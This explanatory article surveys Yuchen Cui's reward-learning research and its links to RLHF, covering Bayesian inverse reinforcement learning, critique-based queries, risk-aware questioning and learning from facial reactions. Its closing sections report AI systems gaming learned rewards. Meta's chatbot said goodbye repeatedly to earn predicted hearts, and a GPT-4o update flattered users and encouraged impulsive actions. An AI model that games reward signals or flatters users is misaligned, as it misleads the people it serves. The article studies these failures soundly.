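# What Yuchen Cui's reward-learning research implies for aligning agents with human intent

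## What problem does Cui's work address?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers what a person wants from what they do or approve of, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer has written down. Yuchen Cui studies this problem in robots, mostly those taught by people who know nothing about robotics. She completed her doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2021 under Scott Niekum, then was a postdoctoral researcher with Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford. She joined UCLA in July 2024, according to UCLA Samueli's *New Faculty Hires*, and now directs the UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab.

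*Interactive Robot Learning from Non-Expert Teachers* (Cui, 2023), a short research statement, explains that a robot in a home or hospital will meet situations its training did not cover, and that the people available to correct it are not experts. Some pay little attention, so their feedback is sparse and noisy. Others communicate through words, gestures and facial expressions, which standard learning methods do not handle well. Teaching also can't take hours, because the robot is meant to save its owner effort. Georgia Tech's *IC Spring Seminar Series with Guest Speaker Yuchen Cui* illustrated the need for such teaching in early 2024, reporting that general-purpose robot policies reached only 50 to 80% on new tasks without further training.

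Cui's statement gives two approaches. In the first, the robot asks questions whose answers are likely to be informative. In the second, it learns more from the signals that people already give, such as facial expressions and gestures. Her work on critiques, in which a person marks stretches of the robot's behaviour as good or bad, follows the first approach, and her work on facial reactions follows the second. Spoken corrections don't fit neatly into either, because the robot does not ask for them but the person means them as instructions.

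Cui states no view on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) or on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, a standard way of training language models on human judgements) in her public talks, course pages or list of publications, though she gave a guest lecture in November 2023 for the University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*. Her closest stated position is on assistance. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), which she wrote with Megha Srivastava and colleagues, argues that systems sharing control with a person should consider the person's long-term skill as well as their immediate performance.

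### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, uses the example of a warehouse robot that restocks shelves. The robot's state at any moment is where its arm is, what it is holding, and what is already on the shelf. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A reward function scores states or actions by how good they are. The robot's task is to find the policy with the highest total score, usually with later scores discounted by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

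A reward function written by hand can leave out things people care about. If a robot earns one point for each item it shelves, it may crush a carton to shelve it sooner, because the rule has no penalty for crushing cartons. An engineer can fix the rule each time a new problem appears, but a shop worker generally can't. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead observes a competent person's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

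Learning a reward function can be more useful than copying behaviour because, as Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), the reward function is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task. If the warehouse moves its shelves, the old arm movements no longer work, but the robot can compute a new policy from a reward for intact goods in the right place. Sometimes the reward is also of interest in itself, as when an economist studies a person's preferences or a poker program models an opponent's.

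A person's behaviour is not enough to identify the reward they are pursuing. Ramachandran and Amir describe a small world in which a person's best action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. The person might choose this action because they value the first state and want to return to it, or because they value one of the other two. A reward of zero everywhere would also explain the choice, since it makes every policy equally good.

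Ramachandran and Amir therefore compute a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one. This is Bayesian IRL. It needs a prior, which gives each reward function a probability before any evidence comes in, and a likelihood, which gives the probability that a person with reward R would take action a in state s:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a, R))

Here Q is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The person is more likely to choose better actions but may still choose worse ones. The confidence factor α sets how reliable the learner assumes the person's choices are. At α = 0, the person picks at random, so the choice carries no information about the reward. As α grows, the formula approaches the behavior of a person who never errs.

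In a simple example, a person chooses between two actions, and two candidate rewards are equally probable beforehand. Under the first reward, the chosen action has Q = 1 and the alternative has Q = 0. Under the second, the values are reversed. With α = 2, the probability of the observed choice is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, if the first reward is the true one, and 0.12 if the second is. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the first reward from 0.5 to 0.88. With α = 0.5, the same choice raises it only to 0.62.

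If the choice was a slip and the second reward was the true one, the learner with α = 2 is now much further from the truth than the learner with α = 0.5. Whether that does harm depends on what the learner can do next. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the probability-weighted average of the reward functions. Suppose the learner also has a cautious third action, unavailable to the person, that is worth 0.7 under either reward. With α = 0.5, the person's choice has an average value of 0.62, so the learner takes the cautious action and gets 0.7. With α = 2, the average is 0.88, so the learner repeats the person's slip and gets 0.

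A low α also slows learning. After a second identical choice, the probability of the first reward is 0.98 with α = 2 and 0.73 with α = 0.5. The calculation treats the two choices as independent evidence. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the person is trying to maximise the reward, is not experimenting, and follows a policy that does not change over time. Treating the choices as independent is tolerable when mistakes are random. But if a person misjudges the same scene in the same way each time, the learner will become steadily more certain of the wrong reward. A low α delays this, but no positive value prevents it.

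Their experiments used simulated imperfect teachers. In randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, the learner received trajectories from two kinds of agent: one whose training was stopped before it reached the best policy, and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL recovered rewards and policies closer to the true ones than an earlier IRL algorithm did. This is decent evidence that the method tolerates suboptimal teachers, but weaker evidence that it tolerates inattentive people, whose errors may not resemble those of a half-trained program.

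### The same assumption in RLHF

Language models learn from people's judgements in a way that looks quite different at first. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods for language models, describes the usual RLHF procedure, which starts from a model that has already learned to predict text:

1. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks which one is better. Developers collect many such comparisons.
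2. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a single number, so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones.
3. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is now the policy. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can move it.

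The second step needs a formula that connects scores to choices. It is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

This is the Bayesian IRL likelihood for a choice between two options. With r_A and r_B in place of the two Q values and α set to 1, the probability of choosing A is exp(r_A)/(exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the formula above. The same gap therefore gives the same probability in both methods. The person prefers A with probability 0.88 when r_A exceeds r_B by 2, and with probability 0.62 when it exceeds r_B by 0.5. Both methods assume that the person sometimes chooses the worse option, but does so less often as the gap grows.

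The scale of the reward model absorbs the confidence factor α, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the formula as doubling α. When labellers often disagree about a pair, training shrinks the gap between the two scores. But the basic formula has no separate term for who did the labelling, so a careless click counts as much as a considered one. RLHF also usually produces a single reward model, whereas Bayesian IRL keeps a distribution over rewards. The language model therefore trains against a best guess, with no record of which other rewards would have fitted the comparisons about as well.

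People close to Cui's work have criticised this assumption. Knox, who co-wrote Cui's paper on facial reactions, points out in *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference* (2025) that any such formula is in effect a psychological model of how people form preferences. RLHF inverts this model to infer people's desires from their labels. In *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, the announcement of a 2024 workshop that Niekum co-organised, Kleine Buening, Sikchi and colleagues called the usual assumptions "highly questionable", including the assumptions that people decide rationally and are all alike.

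Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward for language models. In Wu's account, developers also use:

- comparisons made by another language model, which cost far less than human ones;
- fixed rules, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct and in the required format, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1;
- the results of running code against unit tests;
- critiques written in ordinary language;
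- scores for the separate steps of a piece of reasoning, where older methods scored only the finished answer.

Some of these do not depend on a model of noisy choice. A unit test passes or fails, so nobody has to infer a person's wishes from the result, although someone had to decide what to test. Comparisons by a language model typically go into the same kind of reward model as human comparisons, so they still rely on a model of noisy choice. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, look for the reward in users' implicit feedback, which brings language-model training close to Cui's second approach.

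### How the form of feedback changes the data

If a person's choice is only as informative as the person is reliable, then how we ask for it matters. The 2021 survey by Cui and colleagues examines this and sorts the ways of teaching a machine into four types. In *showing*, the person demonstrates the task, for instance by placing an item on the shelf. In *categorising*, the person picks a label from a fixed set, such as one overall rating for the robot's attempt. In *sorting*, the person ranks options that the robot presents, as in RLHF comparisons. In *evaluating*, the person gives detailed feedback on what the robot does or proposes to do, segment by segment or by stepping in to correct it. This type includes both critiques and corrections.

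Their organising principle is that the type of interaction affects what the machine learns both directly, through the form of the data, and indirectly, through its effect on the person. A ranking of two grasps gives their order but not whether either is any good, whereas a demonstration can contain an action that the robot would never have proposed. Some types of question are also harder or more tiring than others, and people under a heavier load tend to perform worse, which lowers the quality of their labels and may reduce the number. Both problems can arise in a single question. A person asked to rank two equally bad grasps may struggle to decide, and has no way to express what a good grasp would be.

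Cui and colleagues measure the value of a question by its information gain, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty from the answer. In the two-reward example, the learner starts with one bit of uncertainty. One answer from a person whose choices follow the formula with α = 2 removes about 0.47 bits, compared with about 0.04 bits when α = 0.5. So a question that looks slightly less informative before reliability is considered could easily be the better one to ask if people answer it more reliably.

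When they wrote, the size of that effect in practice was unknown. They found studies showing that the type of interaction changes people's workload and their view of the learner, but none that examined how those differences affected what the machine learned. They also note that many algorithms apply the same rational or noisily rational model of the teacher to different types of feedback, despite plenty of evidence from psychology that people do not decide that way. In one of their examples, a teacher who knows that the robot is learning deliberately takes a worse action because it makes the point more clearly. The Bayesian IRL likelihood treats that action as evidence for a reward that the teacher does not hold, and gives it more weight as the confidence factor increases.

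## What can an agent learn by asking for critiques?

People who teach a robot by demonstration often don't know which demonstrations it still needs. Sometimes they can't give one at all, for instance when a robot in difficulty contacts a remote call centre. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum propose ARC, a method in which the robot chooses a trajectory to show and the person marks the good and bad stretches. The person only has to recognise good behaviour, not produce it, and a few marks are enough to label every step.

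### How ARC chooses a trajectory

ARC starts from the belief over reward functions that Bayesian IRL provides. Each round has six steps:

1. Sample reward functions from the current belief.
2. For each sampled reward, compute the best policy and generate a trajectory from it.
3. Predict the person's critique of each trajectory, using the average probability across the samples that each action is good.
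4. Score each trajectory by its expected information gain.
5. Show the person the trajectory with the highest score. They mark the points where the behaviour turns from good to bad or back, and label the segments.
6. Give every action the label of its segment, and update the belief.

The second step is a compromise. With four actions, there are 65,536 possible eight-step action sequences from a given start, too many to score. Picking the most informative action at each step would be faster, but the robot might move back and forth between two states, which is hard to judge. A trajectory based on a single sampled reward at least has a consistent goal.

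To score an action, ARC calculates how far the robot's belief would move if the person called the action good and how far if they called it bad, then weights each change by the predicted probability of that answer. Without the weights, the robot would favour questions where a very unlikely answer would change its belief a lot. A trajectory's score is the sum of its actions' scores, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step because later scores depend on the earlier predictions being right.

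The update needs a likelihood for each label:

P(good | s, a, R) = exp(α Q(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s, b, R))

P(bad | s, a, R) = 1 − P(good | s, a, R)

The sum runs over all actions b available in state s. In Bayesian IRL, the first formula is the probability that the person *chooses* action a. ARC uses it as the probability that a is *one of the best* actions. These probabilities differ when actions tie for best. If two actions tie, each gets at most 0.5 however high α is, although a perfect expert would call both good every time. With four tied actions, the formula gives each a 75% chance of being called bad.

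A "good" label on one of two tied actions therefore counts in favour of a reward that ranks that action strictly first. ARC can recover if the person also labels the other action good. A reward that ties the actions then gives the two labels a joint probability of 0.25, and no reward that ranks one above the other gives a higher probability.

### Tests with a simulated expert

Cui and Niekum tested ARC on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent moves around an 8×8 grid whose cells have random features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. In the other, a robot learns where to place an object relative to two others on a table. They ran 100 trials for each of four feature counts (8 to 48) in the grid task and for each of four true rewards in the placing task. They compared ARC with random trajectory queries and with active sampling, an earlier method that asks for the correct action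 in the states where the learner is least sure what the person would do. Active sampling got eight demonstrated actions for every eight-step trajectory ARC showed.

Active sampling has an advantage on each query because it asks for a demonstration. If one of four actions is best and the learner considers each equally likely, a perfect demonstration supplies 2 bits of information, while a good-or-bad label on one action supplies 0.81 bits on average. In the grids, ARC's loss after four queries was about midway between the losses of active sampling and random queries. After 12 queries, it was very close to active sampling's loss, and lower in the grids with fewer features. In the placing task, ARC beat both methods after five queries, partly because one of the true rewards contained ties and active sampling could not collect all the tied actions.

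When measured by labelling effort, ARC also beat both methods in the 48-feature grids. An eight-step trajectory needed about two segmentation points on average, so the robot would get eight labels from a few marks by the person. But Cui and Niekum assumed that a segmentation point takes as much effort as a demonstrated action. Their expert was a program that followed the optimal policy under the true reward, and they left a study with people to future work.

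They also ran ARC with 10, 20 and 40% noise in the labels, in grids with 16 features. Noise hurt ARC when α was 100, and at 40% noise, lowering α to as little as 10 improved the results. To see why, suppose the better of two actions is worth 0.05 more than the other and the expert wrongly labels it bad. That one label favours the reverse ranking by 148 to 1 when α is 100, but by only 1.65 to 1 when α is 10. The second ratio is close to 1.5 to 1, the correct ratio for an expert who is right 60% of the time.

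People's mistakes in critiques would probably affect several actions in a row. Someone who marks a turning point three steps late mislabels three consecutive actions, and ARC treats those labels as three independent pieces of evidence. Cui and Niekum suggest, but did not test, setting α separately for each action according to how well its label agrees with the other evidence. This would help more with isolated mistakes than with a person who is consistently late.

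### How much effort does a critique take?

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol, Admoni and Simmons measured the effort of giving different kinds of feedback with 144 online participants. Half captioned images, and half worked with a game in which a lunar lander has to touch down upright between two flags. Each player flew the lander, gave flights a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two flights, and used a slider to select the best part of a flight. Selecting the best part is a simple form of critique.

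Participants rated selecting the best portion as the most mentally demanding and most frustrating of the four, and it took them the longest. They ranked it last in both tasks, and in the lander game they liked flying the lander best. As an objective measure of mental load, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. In the image task they reacted fastest during the critique-like question, which conflicts with their ratings. Koppol and colleagues suggest that spending longer on these questions may have given people more chances to respond to the circle.

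Selecting one portion is easier than ARC's full segmentation, though steering a lander with four keys is also much easier than guiding a robot arm. The study doesn't establish how much effort a critique takes in ARC, but it makes the assumption of equal effort hard to defend. ARC uses two or three marks where active sampling uses eight demonstrated actions, so its advantage would disappear if a mark took about three times as much effort as an action. The threshold is probably lower, because a demonstrated action carries more information.

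### Asking where a mistake could be costly

ARC is also slow because it re-estimates the belief twice for every action in every candidate trajectory, once for each possible label. And it asks questions to reduce uncertainty about the reward even when that uncertainty doesn't affect what the robot should do. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) instead directs questions to states where the robot's current policy might do badly.

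The robot first computes the best policy π for the most probable reward function. For each state s and each sampled reward R, it then calculates the policy loss:

loss(s, R) = V*(s, R) − V^π(s, R)

V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would collect from s, and V^π is what the robot's policy would collect. The 95% value-at-risk at s is the loss that the robot's policy exceeds under only 5% of the sampled rewards. The robot asks for help in the state where this value is highest. It can request the correct action there, or show the trajectory that its policy would follow and request a critique. It stops asking when the highest value-at-risk falls below a threshold, such as 5% of the best achievable reward.

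In one example, every route from the right side of a grid crosses a blue cell of unknown value. Active sampling asks about that area twice. The risk-aware method asks once, then moves on, because the robot can't avoid the blue cell whatever its value.

ARC learned more from each query than the risk-aware method, but in 8×8 grids with 48 features it took 866 seconds to choose a trajectory, compared with 0.01 seconds. ARC therefore makes sense when the person's time is scarce and the robot can compute for about a quarter of an hour between questions, which is rarely practical when the person is waiting beside it. The risk-aware method was only slightly better than random queries in these grids, where almost any trajectory was informative. Its lead over random queries was much larger in a grid with sparse rewards and few informative starting points. In a similar grid where the agent could start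 anywhere, random queries needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the risk-aware method to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

Brown and colleagues also taught a robot to place a vase in the centre of a cluttered table and a spoon in a bowl. The robot considered 50 random arrangements of the objects and asked where the item should go in the arrangement with the highest value-at-risk. Over 100 trials, these questions led to smaller placement errors than random ones. The value-at-risk stayed above the actual worst error and moved closer to it with more demonstrations. The demonstrations were synthetic, but the researchers later checked the learned rewards on a real robot.

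### Does the stopping rule make the robot safe?

Brown and colleagues write that a robot can use the method to determine when it has had enough demonstrations "to safely perform a task". This is the closest this line of work comes to a safety guarantee. But value-at-risk measures disagreement among the sampled reward functions, so it misses any loss that none of them can represent.

Suppose the owner of the vase also wants it out of a toddler's reach, but the robot's features describe only the objects on the table and not the high chair beside it. Because no sampled reward depends on the chair, the samples can agree almost perfectly and value-at-risk can fall below the threshold. The robot can then stop asking while the vase is next to the child. The experiment could not reveal this failure because its features covered both preferences under test. A master's thesis at the CMU Robotics Institute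 compared three reward structures and found that an agent typically learns best when its structure matches the teacher's.

The bound also depends on the confidence factor. In the earlier example of two candidate rewards and two actions, choosing the wrong reward gives a loss of 1. Suppose the robot stops asking once the less likely reward has a probability below 5%. If the person's true confidence factor is 0.5 and the robot knows this, it stops when one answer leads the other by six, and it chooses the wrong reward about 5% of the time. If the robot wrongly assumes a factor of 2, it stops at a lead of two and chooses the wrong reward 27% of the time, while reporting the same 95% confidence.

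Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a different weakness in asking where value-at-risk is highest. In their example, a choice worth plus or minus 2 always leads to a second choice worth plus or minus 10, and the robot doesn't know which action is better in either state. Value-at-risk is highest in the first state because the losses from both choices add up there, so the robot asks there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the answer lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking in the second state would have lowered it to 1.

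Bajgar and colleagues still consider the risk-aware method a strong option, and it roughly matched their own in 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere. In larger grids with only two starting states, their best variant did much better. They also prove the first bound on the number of questions an active IRL method needs when the expert makes mistakes. The bound is very loose. For 64 states, four actions and a 10% chance of failure, it exceeds 900 million questions, while their best variant met the same kind of criterion within 50 questions in the experiment with two starting states. The proof also assumes that the learner knows the person's confidence factor, so it does not rule out the 27% error rate above.

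### Critiques of language-model answers

In standard RLHF, people compare whole answers. Cui and Niekum object to comparing whole trajectories in robotics, because two trajectories may have different flaws and a person may struggle to say which is better overall. People can compare short segments instead, and Christiano and colleagues had already trained a reward model this way in 2017. Shorter segments are less likely to present such a mix of flaws, but people see less context when judging them. A sentence in an essay, for example, may be good or bad only because of what comes three paragraphs later.

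*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to comparing whole answers and uses feedback similar to ARC's critiques. Human annotators read two long answers, highlighted the spans they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons for their choices. The language model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, and each rewrite became a training pair in which the new version counts as better than the old.

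This took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for choosing the better one. Koppol and colleagues found a much larger difference, probably because their alternatives were quick, whereas here the annotators had to read both answers carefully in either case. In comparisons judged by people, the model trained on critiques reached an Elo rating (a chess-style score for head-to-head results) of 1634, against 1465 for the model trained on ordinary choices. The 95% interval for the gap was 4 to 247 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and it comes from the critiques and the rewriting together.

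Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on which exact spans to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to mark every flaw, so leaving a span unmarked doesn't mean they approved of it. ARC's likelihood would have to be changed to use such data, because it requires a judgment on every step.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to train a reward model that writes its own critique before choosing between two answers. Developers usually reward such a model only for choosing correctly, but with just two options, it can often do so for bad reasons. The training data included 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 that recorded only which answer was preferred. A language model turned the human critiques into checklists of points that a good critique should cover, and a second model learned to write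 checklists for the remaining comparisons. The reward model earned extra reward for covering those points correctly, but only if its choice was also right.

Across seven benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 69.2%, compared with 65.9% after training on choices alone. Performance rose as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000. A person wrote each critique, but automated steps decided which parts of it became checklist items.

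Other methods get critiques without asking people. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o marks up to two good and two poor phrases in a summary. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates critiques of each step for agents that must question a user before they can solve a problem. A question counts as good if the answer reveals something new. Training then shifts credit from the bad steps of a trajectory to the good ones.

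Zou and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the benefit of the critiques is proportional to 2 × accuracy − 1, where accuracy gives more weight to steps with more influence on training. Critiques that are right 70% of the time should therefore give 40% of the full benefit, and coin flips should give none. They then flipped some of the labels at random and measured the agents' scores:

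| Task | No critiques | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a user's preferences | 18.3 | 80.3 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Troubleshooting | 21.3 | 36.0 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 23.3 |

Wrong labels lowered the score a lot, but never below that of training without critiques. The preference results vary too much to confirm the formula. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information, yet the score was 12 points above the baseline, so either the runs vary widely or part of the gain doesn't depend on the content of the critiques.

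### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The original RLHF method chose its queries actively. It trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025). *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about pairs with nearly equal rewards because they are the most ambiguous.

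However, ambiguity can have two causes. In the earlier two-reward example, the candidate rewards favor different options, so the person's choice is informative. If every plausible reward gives both options an even chance, the choice is just as hard to predict, but the learner gains nothing from it. Bajgar and colleagues show that an earlier method missed this difference because it asked wherever the person's next action was hardest to predict. It kept returning to a "jail" cell where all actions were equivalent, and it learned nothing.

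Experiments with language models have given mixed results on how much the choice of questions matters. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the performance of ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Their system estimates its uncertainty about the reward and uses that estimate to choose pairs for comparison. It also updates the reward model and the language model after every batch, and makes a small change to the training signal that prevents collapses late in training, so the tenfold reduction in comparisons does not come from better questions alone.

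Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection had almost no benefit in models of up to seven billion parameters, although each cycle took about 20 times as long. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Active selection prevented some collapses in general ability in the weakest model but did not raise win rates.

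The difference in how the two systems pick pairs helps reconcile their results. Oh and colleagues selected the prompts on which the model's answers varied most, and then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. This is nearly the opposite of looking for close calls, and it doesn't estimate how unsure the system is about the reward. Their result is good evidence against that rule but weaker evidence against active queries in general. A model supplied every label in both experiments, so neither could measure whether people answer less reliably when the system keeps giving them the hardest pairs.

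## Can unintended reactions show what a person wants?

Critiques and comparisons take a person's time, even when the robot chooses its questions well. But people also react to robots without meaning to teach them, for instance by scowling at a robot vacuum. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to learn from such reactions, which take no extra effort from the person. They expected this implicit feedback to be less informative and harder to interpret than deliberate teaching, so they proposed it as a supplement.

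### How EMPATHIC learns to read faces

EMPATHIC first trains a neural network to predict rewards from people's reactions, then uses the predictions to teach an agent. The first stage needs recordings of people reacting to events whose value to them is known. Cui and colleagues made that value known by paying people according to the agent's score.

Seventeen observers, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated bus drive around an 8×8 grid. The bus earned $6 for each passenger it picked up and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each observer started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease the bus for each of three sessions. They gained or lost chips according to the bus's score and exchanged what was left for a gift card. The bus switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave observers both gains and losses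 to react to.

The payment gave observers a reason to want a high score, so the researchers could label the face after a crash as a reaction to −5. Without the payment, they would have known when the bus hit a car but not whether the observer minded. The label is only approximate, because a student might still find a crash that cost $5 funny. Earlier studies had asked people to teach with their faces, but here the researchers told observers only that they were recording reactions for research.

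Software measures the observer's head position and facial muscle activity in each video frame. The network takes these measurements over a short window and gives a probability for each of the three rewards. During training, it also learns to predict when the observer smiled, frowned, nodded and so on, using notes that two of the researchers made from the videos. This extra task helps because the dataset is small.

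The network gets no information about the state of the game or what the bus did. With that information, it could learn that parked cars mean −5 and ignore the face, which would make it useless in a task without parked cars. A network that uses only the face can at least be tried on other tasks.

In the second stage, the agent doesn't know which object carries which reward. It starts by treating the six possible assignments as equally likely. Each time the bus hits an object, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the network's reading of the observer's face. Suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.5 to +6, 0.2 to −1 and 0.3 to −5. The probability that this type of object is worth +6 rises from 0.33 to 0.5, and a second identical reading raises it to 0.66. The agent then follows a good policy for the most probable assignment.

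### How well did it work?

Six of the researchers first watched one episode from each observer, with the objects disguised, and tried to rank the three object types by value from the observer's face. Five did better than chance, but only one did so significantly. That person put 78% of pairs in the right order, compared with a group average of 60%. The faces therefore contained useful information, but most of the researchers had trouble extracting it.

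The network also did better than chance at this ranking task on episodes held out of its training (p = 0.0024, or 0.0207 without the gesture notes). It had trained on other episodes from the same observers, so the result doesn't show that it can interpret the reactions of people it wasn't trained on.

A live test with ten new observers addressed this. The bus updated its belief about the rewards during a single session with each person. It earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up assigning the highest probability to rewards that lead to optimal behaviour. Because of the pandemic, the researchers tested unpaid friends at home and skipped the usual practice drive. Cui and colleagues suspect this made the results worse, since the observers had no particular reason to want a high score. But friends may react more openly than strangers.

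The researchers also tested the network on a different task, in which a robot arm put items into a recycling bin. A can was worth +2 and anything else −1. Fourteen of the original observers each watched seven of eight pre-programmed trajectories, and the network scored how positive their faces looked. Averaged across observers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true values (p = 0.034), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is a good result for a network trained only on the driving game. But it relies on averaging scores from several people whose faces were already in the training data, and a robot at home may have only one person to watch.

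Attempts failed to predict subtler quantities, such as whether each action was the best available. A person's face looks nearly the same from one moment to the next, even when the correct label changes. EMPATHIC can therefore evaluate a distinct event such as a crash, but it can't label every step as a critique does.

### How reactions can mislead

Smiles were among the most common reactions, but they did not correlate strongly with good or bad events. People smile from satisfaction, amusement or frustration, although several earlier systems had counted a smile as approval. Frowns and nods were more informative.

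Reactions are also hard to match to events, because they tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The best network used only the period after the event, so it could treat anticipation of the next event as a response to the last one. If the bus picks up a passenger and then heads for a parked car, the network may treat the observer's wince as a negative reaction to the pickup.

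Reactions to −1 and −5 also looked alike. Cui and colleagues started the agent with various wrong beliefs, and the hardest one to correct was a 90% confidence in a ranking that swapped these two. A household robot with this problem might learn that its owner dislikes both scratched tables and broken vases, but not which is worse.

A person's expectations also change, so someone who has watched the bus hit five cars may not react to the sixth. EMPATHIC's network does not model this. The network also assumes that the person is reacting to the agent, which was reasonable in an isolated room with little else to watch. Kate Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, describes a less controlled case in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025). A woman playing Space Invaders alongside an artificial teammate looked confused and upset because she had just lost her first life, but she appeared to be reacting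 to something the teammate had done.

Finally, people differ in how they express themselves. The network learns how reliable faces are on average, but that average can be badly wrong for one person. If someone habitually smiles when frustrated, the error is systematic, so more data won't correct it.

Candon concluded that learning from implicit feedback alone was too hard, and now combines it with "good job" and "bad job" buttons. But players absorbed in a game rarely pressed the buttons. She suggests that a robot could use a person's visible reactions to decide when to ask for feedback.

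Cui and colleagues name three risks. The network may work poorly for groups missing from its training data. Companies could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, then use them to infer sensitive beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. And people who know that a robot adapts to their facial expressions could manipulate it, which might endanger others in a place such as a hospital. The last two risks are hard to reduce together, because people must know about the system to consent to it, but knowing about it makes their reactions less spontaneous.

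### Evidence of a reward, or the reward itself?

The bus in EMPATHIC uses an observer's reactions to infer which objects the observer values, then pursues those objects. It receives no reward for the reactions themselves. An agent rewarded for the reactions learns to do whatever makes the observer smile.

Suppose picking up a passenger makes the observer smile 30% of the time, while driving in circles, which earns nothing, makes them smile 60% of the time. An agent that maximises smiles will drive in circles, but EMPATHIC's bus won't, because none of its six hypotheses gives any value to doing so.

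Bayesian inference provides this protection only because the list of hypotheses is short, though. If the list also included the possibility that the observer values driving in circles, and the network mapped smiles to +6, the bus would soon conclude that the observer does value it. To avoid the mistake, the bus would need a model of why people smile, including at silly behaviour. EMPATHIC's network can't provide one because its input doesn't include what the bus did. Leaving out the task state makes the network easier to reuse, but also prevents it from discounting a smile that the agent provoked.

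*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses reactions directly as the reward. Software decodes a person's brain signals into frequent rewards, which are used to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The arm did much better than with sparse rewards and about as well as with a dense reward that didn't use brain signals. A robot arm probably has few ways to please an observer without doing the task, but a chatbot has many more because it talks to the person whose reaction it is trying to improve.

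### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Meta tried something close to maximising smiles. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a heart. Users click hearts deliberately, but often to end a chat warmly rather than to instruct the chatbot. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

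Han and colleagues then added the predictions to the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. When the predictions were given the higher of two weights, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. The prediction was accurate for chatbots that weren't trained to earn hearts, but became a less useful measure of quality once a chatbot was.

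OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

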